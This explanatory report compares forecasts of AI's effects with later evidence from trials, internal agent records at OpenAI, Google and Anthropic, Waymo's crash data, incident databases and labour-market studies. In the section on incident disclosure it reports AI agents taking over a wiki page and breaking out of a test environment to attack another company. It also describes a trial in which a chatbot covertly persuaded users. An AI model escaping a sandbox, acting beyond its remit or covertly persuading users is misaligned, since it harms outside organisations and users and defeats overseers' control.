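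Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. A forecaster who multiplied the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD by 0.51 to correct for exposure would have predicted about 0.18 SD, still five times the actual effect. The covert arguments were also much weaker. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income, the chatbot wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing may matter too, since researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

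Velez and colleagues also tried to forecast exposure by replaying each user's earlier conversations with the persuasive instructions, much as OpenAI does in deployment simulation. The replay forecast the chatbot's behavior fairly well. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third. But the replay did not forecast the effect on people, since opinions changed no more in the top third than in the lowest.

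Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power measured in studies hasn't appeared in the real world. The covert trial supports this for one kind of influence on one issue. A company that argues more forcefully might have a larger effect, but users noticed even this restrained attempt and became slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot.

### Help for novices in biology

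The same gap between tests and real use affects forecasts of how much AI will help novices with biology, such as those the Forecasting Research Institute collected in July 2025. A model may answer written questions well and still be of little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask or lacks practical skill. A randomized laboratory trial can measure how much a model helps in practice by giving some novices a model and others only ordinary sources, such as a search engine. According to Becker and colleagues, earlier research on how much AI helps with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks had mixed results.

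Trials are likely to give mixed results when few novices succeed. If 10% of 100 novices complete a task with a search engine and 14% of another 100 complete it with AI, the difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 13. That result is consistent with both a forecast that AI would make no difference and a forecast that it would double the success rate.

### Carrying a result to a new population

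Researchers usually apply a trial's result to a new population by averaging the effects in different groups of people, weighted by each group's share of that population. A developer can recalculate a failure rate for a new mix of short and long tasks in the same way.

In the Sierra Leone trial, students who were already better at mathematics gained more. The estimated effect rose by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD of initial skill, so it was about 0.45 SD for a student who started one SD above average and about 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below.

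Suppose that a population contains only these two types of student.

| Population | Stronger students | Weaker students | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the trial | 50% | 50% | 0.26 SD |
| New district | 20% | 80% | 0.14 SD |

For the new district, the predicted gain is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.14 SD. A district that copied the trial's average would expect almost twice that. The prediction is still imprecise, because the confidence interval for how quickly the effect rises with skill runs from 0.074 to 0.315. That uncertainty alone allows a gain from 0.07 to 0.21 SD.

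Reweighting assumes that a student of a given type would gain the same amount in both places, which requires the system, the task and the incentives to stay the same. Suppose the new district makes the tutor optional, and students use it a third as much as in the trial. If the gain is proportional to use, it falls from 0.14 to about 0.05 SD. If students also do less ordinary homework because they expect the tutor to help them before the exam, and this lowers their scores by 0.10 SD, the overall effect is about −0.05 SD, and the forecast has the wrong sign even though it used the correct mix of students.

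Changing the system or the task can cause similar problems. A new model might give away answers that the old one withheld. An exam on long proofs instead of short calculations might require skills students never practiced with the tutor.

The other tutor trials show how little the mix of students can explain. A weighted average of group effects always lies between the lowest and the highest. Reweighting these two groups in the Sierra Leone data could only give forecasts between 0.06 and 0.45 SD, so it could not have predicted Maryland's −0.37.

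A forecast for Tennessee based on the Sierra Leone results might have been accurate, but largely by luck. The Tennessee students were all below grade level, so a forecaster might have given Sierra Leone's weaker group a weight of 100% and predicted 0.06 SD, almost exactly the yearly gain that Oreopoulos and Low found. But the Tennessee students hardly used the tutor, while those in Sierra Leone worked with it in organized lessons, and "weaker" means something different in each place.

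Researchers can check these assumptions by running trials in several settings and using the results of some to predict the results of the others. They also need to record how people used the system, because a difference in use can look like a difference between populations. Even then, a trial gives no direct estimate for a group it left out. For example, researchers can't reweight the results of METR's second trial to represent developers who refuse to work without AI.

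### How quickly a trial goes out of date

METR's first trial ended in June 2025. Within months, its estimate for the developers who returned had changed from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, although the later figure is much less reliable. A manager who concluded from the first result in early 2026 that AI slows experienced programmers down would have been relying on evidence about tools that many of them no longer used.

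Some AI systems change during a trial. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial because ordinary classes would also get the newer version, but the result is therefore an average over two models. In Tennessee, Khan Academy made its tutor open automatically in January 2026, during the trial's second year.

The comparison group changes as well. Students without an official tutor can use a chatbot at home, so a trial measures what the tutor adds to whatever AI they already use. In the trial at 19 universities, every instructor in the control group adopted AI tools the next time they taught, so researchers could no longer use those instructors' classes to measure outcomes without the tools.

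One way to keep up with changing models is to keep a trial open. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, then randomly assigned those in the AI group to different models. It added new models as they became available. This lets researchers test a new model without designing a new trial, and compare it with older models on the same kind of lesson. But the students took part in arranged lessons, so the study can't show how many would use the tutor at home.

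A better model could quickly overturn the result of METR's first trial, which depended on unreliable code. It would do less to change the results in Tennessee, where students rarely asked for help, or in the covert persuasion trial, where the subject rarely came up. A change in the product could matter more in those two cases. Khan Academy has since redesigned its tutor to start conversations itself, and Oreopoulos and Low's figures, which predate the redesign, don't measure how students will respond to it.

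## Records of AI systems at work

A company can record how its staff use AI for as long as they use it, whereas a trial ends on a fixed date. Company records also cover people who would refuse to join a trial like METR's because they don't want to work without AI, so they can help test whether benchmark trends describe ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart of time horizons as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published data on AI use inside their own companies. In these data, the tasks that AI completed reliably and without help were much shorter than benchmarks implied.

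### How OpenAI counts a finished task

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI measures its agents' success. An AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded at the task a researcher gave it. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excludes those with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November report with the same main title, estimates how often agents completed a task without anyone stepping in. The table shows these estimates as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

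| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates depend heavily on the counting rules. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks in the longer group involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, and both reports use the same definition of success, agents with some help succeeded at more than 70% of those tasks.

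Leaving out unclear outcomes could matter just as much. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 tasks have an unclear outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the other 600. The true success rate for all 1,000 tasks could then be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

Between March and October, researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If a team delegated equal numbers of both, its agents would succeed 52% of the time. If the team learned to make four-fifths of its requests training-run checks, the rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents.

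### Naam's comparison

Naam extrapolates horizons from benchmarks by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's scale, then compares them with these records. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons forecast in *AI 2027* are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the companies' internal horizons with 26.7 hours, the extrapolated horizon for the most capable models on September 1. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's internal horizon with the benchmark estimate for the same model, which is between six and seven hours.

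Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so an agent can complete many long tasks and still fail more than a fifth of short ones. A horizon of 12 minutes is therefore compatible with a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours. A rough check is to fit METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's two October rates, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The curve gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% figure is less certain, because it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group.

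In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it announced in its September report that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's claim is compatible with a 12-minute horizon, since the definition allows human direction and doesn't require any particular success rate. But OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements itself, so its success is weak evidence of how well an outsider could have forecast the date.

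### Growth at two levels of reliability

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The two sets of success rates allow a rough test over a slightly longer period. Each forecast in the table starts from the fitted horizons for March and applies one of three simple rules. The shortest doubling time, 3.6 months, is the estimate by Kinniment and colleagues at METR.

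| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October forecast: no change | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October forecast: doubling every 7 months | 1.7 hours | 25 minutes |
| October forecast: doubling every 3.6 months | 3.3 hours | 49 minutes |
| October, from OpenAI's rates | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, both trend rules were more accurate than "no change", and METR's old seven-month trend came closest. At 80%, "no change" was the most accurate. Benchmark trends were therefore fairly accurate about the growth in what agents could sometimes do, but greatly overestimated the growth in what they could do reliably. These results are calculated from four percentages, and the change in delegated tasks could have affected any of them.

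### Whether the horizons measure the same thing

Naam responds to three criticisms: that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. A lead by Anthropic could explain part of the larger ratios, which use the best models from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41.

Impossible tasks could explain much more. METR chooses tasks that have a solution, while a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to find an improvement that doesn't exist. If a share x of tasks fails whatever their length, the success rate becomes

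P = (1 − x) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

As before, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon without such failures, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The table uses a β of 0.86.

| Share of tasks that always fail | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 15% | 5 |
| 19% | 33 |
| 20% or more | no task is short enough |

If 19% of tasks always failed, this alone would produce the gap that Naam found for OpenAI. The 50% horizon would shrink by a factor of only 1.7. Such failures could also explain why the 80% horizon hardly grew, since a better model would still fail these tasks if they are impossible.

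But some failures unrelated to length are the model's fault. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that perform at expert level on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. An employer would be right to count those failures against the AI. Researchers could distinguish failures that are the model's fault from those that aren't by giving people a random sample of the failed tasks and recording how many they complete.

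METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, whereas OpenAI's figure is an estimate of how long a person would need. If that estimate assumes a researcher who knows the code and needs a third of the time, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would be a 36-minute task on METR's scale. If, in addition, nobody could finish 10% of the tasks, the ratio would fall from 33 to about 5. Both corrections are guesses, but they show that ordinary differences in measurement could explain most, but not all, of the gap.

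A ratio is also unstable when the smaller number is around ten minutes. Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. If the same is true of tasks at OpenAI, a slight change in the model or the scoring could raise the model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 and lower the ratio from about 130 to 13.

Agents could still be useful even if the gap were large. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and checking the agent's work takes 15 minutes. If the researcher tries the agent first and does the task herself when it fails, she spends 0.25 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.87 hours on average, a saving of 38%. If checking takes more than about 1.4 hours, trying the agent first is slower than doing the task herself. Forecasting how much agents will speed up research therefore also requires predicting how long people will spend checking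 their work.

OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents worth using. The Rundown AI reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That question was hypothetical, and METR's first trial found that people misjudged how much AI helped them.

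### Shares of work at Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its model of that name, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but that people remained involved and there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

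Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the figure come from Claude itself.

| Company | Share done by AI | What the share counts | Human involvement allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
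| OpenAI, October | 46% | Delegated tasks of 2–4 hours | None during the task |
| Anthropic, August | 26% | All AI research and development, weighted by human time | Supervision and part of the task |
| Google, autumn | about 12% | Code changes | None |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the companies. OpenAI's figure leaves out tasks that researchers didn't delegate. If its agents succeeded at 90% of delegated tasks but researchers delegated only a tenth of their work, AI would complete 9% of the total. Google's figure counts all changes equally, whatever their size. If the 12 in 100 changes that AI makes alone would each take a person 15 minutes, and the other 88 would each take two hours, AI alone does less than 2% of the work.

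A programmer may steer an agent that could have finished alone, so the 88% also doesn't measure failure. That share could fall because models improve, because managers allow agents more independence, or because agents make many tiny changes. To predict it, a forecaster needs to consider company policy as well as AI's abilities.

### Real tasks without an answer key

METR's earlier tasks had results that a computer could check, but its November update added longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

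A forecast of these results based on the models' coding scores would have been too optimistic. The tasks are more like choosing a research direction than writing a program, and models get less practice at such work in reinforcement learning. But human scorers have their own tastes, and they may judge an evaluation more harshly if they know an AI wrote it.

OpenAI's internal records show a similar difference. High-level planning made up very little of the text its agents produced between January and August. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, at least the ideas that OpenAI sampled. They also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, so AI's share of the ideas may be rising.

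Progress on physical tasks has been faster than one might expect from a language model. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a robotics experiment in which people working with Claude took 181 minutes to complete a set of tasks. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all but one of them in under ten minutes. It failed to move a ball back to its starting position after hitting it, which people had also found hard. A few tasks with one robot can't give a reliable success rate.

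Outsiders can inspect AI systems' work in mathematics. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A success rate calculated on the day of release would have been too high. The three withdrawals stemmed from the same sign error, so counting them separately would exaggerate how often the model makes such errors.

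### Waymo's average and the closed freeway

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, has one of the longest records of an AI system operating in public. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

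Over this many miles, chance has little effect on the estimate. If comparable drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave about 194. Chance variation in a count of 194 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 167 to 222, or a reduction of between 79% and 85%. The choice of comparison has a larger effect. For example, people don't report every minor crash, which can make human drivers look safer than they are. An analyst also has to adjust for the cities, roads and weather in which the cars drive.

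Waymo's record is much less informative about rare outcomes such as fatal crashes. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 7% chance of no fatal crashes over that distance, so even a record without one would be only moderate evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths.

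On November 11, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered an area closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

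This incident does not affect the injury rate because the cars injured nobody. If Waymo's cars met a closure once every 100,000 miles and wrongly entered one in ten, they would have entered 270 closures in 270 million miles. The company could still correctly report 82% fewer injury crashes if none of these errors caused an injury. A regulator still has good reason to act, because workers may be present at the next closure a car enters.

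Waymo's cars also share software, so they can make the same mistake in the same place. If ten human drivers each have a 1% chance of entering a closure and decide independently, the chance that all ten enter is negligible. If ten cars each have the same 1% chance but run the same program and see nearly the same scene, the chance that all ten enter could be close to 1%. The average number of errors is the same, but the cars' errors are more likely to come in groups, and a regulator is more likely to intervene after a group of errors than after isolated ones.

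A forecaster in June could reasonably have predicted that Waymo's injury rate on familiar streets would stay far below that of human drivers. But predicting how many freeway rides Waymo would give in December required some idea of how the cars would react to unusual road layouts and how California would respond. A long record of safe miles is weak evidence about either if few of those miles included such situations.

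### What logs and incident databases leave out

Waymo can divide its crashes by the miles its cars drove. An incident database, which collects reports of harm from AI, usually has no such figure. The expected number of reports is

reports = N × r × q

N is the number of uses, r is the average number of incidents per use, and q is the chance that an incident gets reported. The table shows made-up numbers for two years.

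| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses (N) | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Incidents per million uses (r) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share reported (q) | 10% | 30% |
| Reports | 100 | 300 |

Reports tripled although the system became twice as safe. A forecaster who extrapolated from the number of reports would wrongly conclude that the system was becoming less safe, but might still predict next year's number of reports well. The database is more useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen, since one confirmed case is enough. Records of use inside a company can show this before a wider release. For example, OpenAI's existing tests had missed the failures that made it pause its model for long tasks, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

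Companies also decide what to disclose. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. Weeks earlier, a different group of its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that was much harder to conceal. If this is typical, incidents that affect other organizations will be more likely to enter public records than those that only the developer notices. Companies may withhold good news too. When METR studied Anthropic's progress, Anthropic removed evidence that it thought could help competitors. Results that show how to speed up AI research are especially likely to be removed for this reason.

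Records are also hard to interpret because systems change while the data is being collected. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so the company's success rates for March and October describe different models. Waymo issued two safety recalls on a single day, one of them with no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). Combining all versions gives a more precise average, but it may not describe any version now in use.

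Logs rarely include a comparison group. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, and the number rose together with their use of agents. But they also had much more computing power, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. Posts in one of the company's main technical help channels fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. The drop is better evidence that agents had replaced some human help, though improved documentation could have had the same effect. METR (2026) has explored estimating time savings from transcripts of coding agents' sessions, but a transcript can't show how long the programmer would have taken without the agent.

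A company's rules can change its records too. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Increased use of other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the total hardly changed. A forecast of no change would have been nearly right for the total but more than twice the actual figure for Astra-class models.

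## Forecasts of jobs, adoption and public life against outcomes

Company records describe only the firms that keep them, so researchers use payroll data, surveys and job advertisements to check forecasts about a whole occupation or country. These sources cover far more people but rarely show who used AI. Many well-known forecasts about jobs therefore start instead from estimates of what AI could do in each job.

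### How researchers score exposure

Occupational exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually take the tasks from O*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 occupations. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and by half if it would need extra software built around it. The exposure of a job is then

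β = (tasks for the model alone + 0.5 × tasks that need extra software) / all tasks

Suppose a customer service job has ten tasks. A model alone could halve the time for four of them, such as drafting replies. Four more would need software that connects the model to customers' accounts, and the last two would not get faster. β counts each task that needs the extra software as half a task, so it is (4 + 2)/10, or 0.6. Exposure would be 0.4 if those tasks didn't count at all and 0.8 if they counted fully.

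Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers had jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had jobs with at least half exposed.

For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne worked with other machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702 occupations, based on traits such as the need for originality, persuasion or dexterity. Their well-known estimate was that 47% of US workers had jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

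The two methods give different results for some jobs. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians a 4.7% probability of automation and writers 3.8%. Human raters scored both jobs as 100% exposed on Eloundou and colleagues' broadest measure.

Neither paper forecast how many jobs would disappear, although people often read the 47% that way. To predict employment from exposure, a forecaster also needs to know how much firms use AI, how much time it saves, and how much more of the service customers buy. If a job has an exposure of 0.6, firms use AI for 30% of the exposed work, and AI halves the time that work takes, the labor needed for each unit of output falls by 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9%. With that same exposure score, employment falls by about 4% if customers then buy 5% more, but rises by about 5% if they buy 15% more.

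### Exposure scores against later data

Georgieff and Milanez (2021) checked an updated version of Frey and Osborne's approach in an OECD paper, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* Across 21 countries, employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones between 2012 and 2019. The risk scores contained some information about which jobs would grow more slowly, but using them to forecast a large loss of jobs by 2019 would have been less accurate than forecasting no change.

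Outcomes for individual occupations varied even more. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% probability of automation, and US employment of telemarketers has since fallen by more than half. They gave accountants and auditors 94%, but the number of US accountants and auditors rose from about 1.3 million in 2012 to almost 1.6 million in 2024.

The newer scores predict fairly well where people use AI. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) scored occupations using 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) found that 37% of conversations with Claude involved computing and mathematical work, which employs only about 3% of US workers. Frey and Osborne had given software application developers a 4% probability of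 automation. But usage data can't show whether a programmer who uses Claude will keep the job, so they test only the first step of a jobs forecast, which is predicting where people will use AI.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

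Hinton made a capability forecast and based a policy recommendation on it. AI did become good at reading some images. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) found that AI support cut the work of reading breast scans by 44% without reducing the number of cancers detected. But demand for radiologists rose. Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that US training programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that his 2016 statement had been too broad, and that it was wrong about timing but not direction.

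One reason is that reading images is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. If AI cut all of that reading by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, it would save about 16% of their time, and a 19% rise in the number of scans would use up the saving. Hospitals also need doctors to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis and to handle images unlike those in the AI's training data.

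Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have caused a shortage that hospitals could not have fixed quickly, because US radiologists train for about five years after medical school. If 3% of radiologists retire each year, five years without new ones would reduce their number by about 14%.

### Employment since ChatGPT

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark about their use of chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours changed for people who used chatbots and people who didn't. The average effect was close to zero, and the first version of the study ruled out effects above 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time.

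The most cited evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

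The same researchers' August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses a simpler measure, so the 16% and 19% figures are not directly comparable. On the simpler measure, the employment gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The researchers found no economy-wide displacement.

The 19% gap compares employment in two groups of occupations and is not the share of jobs that disappeared. Since November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%, so almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed group. AI could have caused some of that growth. If each group starts with 100 people and 10 move from exposed jobs to less exposed ones,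 the gap will be 18% although nobody is out of work.

Such moves could help explain why the gap hasn't produced a jump in unemployment. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment rate in years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion.

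A survey of this kind can miss a moderate effect, so the result is better evidence against a sudden collapse than against a slow decline. If the survey reached 1,500 recent graduates each summer and 7% were unemployed, the difference between two summers would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If the gap in the payroll data continued to widen at its recent pace, employment of young workers in exposed occupations would fall by about 23% in five years relative to the comparison group. To reach 50%, the gap would have to widen more than two and a half times as fast. This is only a rough test, because Amodei gave no probability and did not define an entry-level job.

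### AI, interest rates and policy

Several things changed around the time ChatGPT appeared. The US central bank began raising interest rates quickly in March 2022, which makes it more expensive for firms to expand. A tax change that year made firms spread deductions for software development over several years. Technology companies were also reversing their rapid hiring during the pandemic.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) attribute the decline in young workers' employment mostly to interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They found that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Advertisements for junior and senior positions then fell roughly in parallel. In software engineering and customer service, two prominent exposed occupations, almost half of the decline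 in young workers' employment had happened by June 2023, when few large firms were using AI in production.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because its oldest members turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

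The Stanford researchers reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that the jobs most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. The gap also continued to widen long after rates had peaked.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because a single fall in hiring could widen the gap for four years as workers age. If hiring of 22-year-olds fell by 20% in spring 2022 and stayed at the lower level, the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by 5% of its original size each year until it was 20% smaller in spring 2026. Firms also hire people aged 23 to 25, so the gap would probably reach its full size sooner. If a single fall in hiring in 2022 caused the gap, it should soon stop growing, whereas the spread of AI could make it grow further.

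Researchers can also separate causes by comparing workers within the same firm. Suppose a software company cuts every kind of job by 20% because of interest rates, while a construction company grows by 5%.

| | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | 80 → 64 | 20 → 16 |
| Construction company | 20 → 21 | 80 → 84 |
| Total | 100 → 85 | 100 → 100 |

In total, exposed jobs fall by 15% and the others don't change, even though AI had no effect. Within each company, both kinds of job change by the same percentage, so a comparison within companies correctly finds no effect. But the comparison would miss job losses that AI causes by shrinking whole companies. For example, a firm that sells customer support might lose clients to chatbots and cut both kinds of job by the same percentage.

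When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within firms, the decline became significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. That timing may also explain why the Danish study, whose surveys ended in 2024, found so little. In the August update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the within-firm estimates now depend more on the choice of method. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Part of it continues trends from before generative AI was widespread. They describe the results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

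The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) divides the worsening of young workers' prospects since April 2023 among five factors, including immigration and federal employment. The fall in overall job openings mattered most. Demand for AI-related jobs had a smaller but meaningful effect, especially on new graduates. This division can't fully isolate AI's effect, because AI may also have reduced overall openings.

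A stronger design uses something that changes AI adoption but has no other connection to hiring. Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews this way, so the fall in hiring they found is good evidence that AI can reduce hiring. Their result doesn't show how much of the national decline AI caused.

### Call centers as a test case

Call centers are a good test because many people expected AI to replace call center workers early. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some kinds of jobs would be "totally, totally gone" and singled out customer support (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). In May 2026, he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly AI would displace workers.

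Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) reports that worldwide call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, the first such declines since at least 2009. The industry in the Philippines, the largest center for outsourced telephone support, reported growth instead. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that contact center and business process jobs there rose by about 60,000, or 3.7%, in 2025, to 1.68 million.

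The two figures support different forecasts, but both can be right. If the Philippines has a tenth of the world's call center jobs, and jobs there grew by 7% while the world total fell by 5.3%, then jobs elsewhere fell by 6.7%. The Philippine figure also includes office work other than answering calls.

| Forecast | World, 5.3% below peak | Philippines, up 3.7% in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support will be "gone" | Right direction, far too large so far | Wrong direction so far |
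| No change | Too high by about 6% | Too low by about 4% |
| Past growth continues | Wrong direction | Right direction |

Of the three predictions, "no change" was the most accurate for the world, and some version of "the trend continues" was the most accurate for the Philippines. Altman didn't say when employment would fall, so it could still fall as far as he suggested.

A forecast of job growth can still include a large effect of AI. Sellers reports that the research firm Cavell expects the number of human agents to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029. Cavell also estimates that automation will prevent the addition of another 1.9 million jobs. Its forecast without automation would therefore be 18.7 million, so it expects AI to make employment in 2029 about 10% lower than it would otherwise be. Revelio's data contradict the forecast growth so far, but nobody can test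 the 10% estimate, because that would require observing employment in a world without AI.

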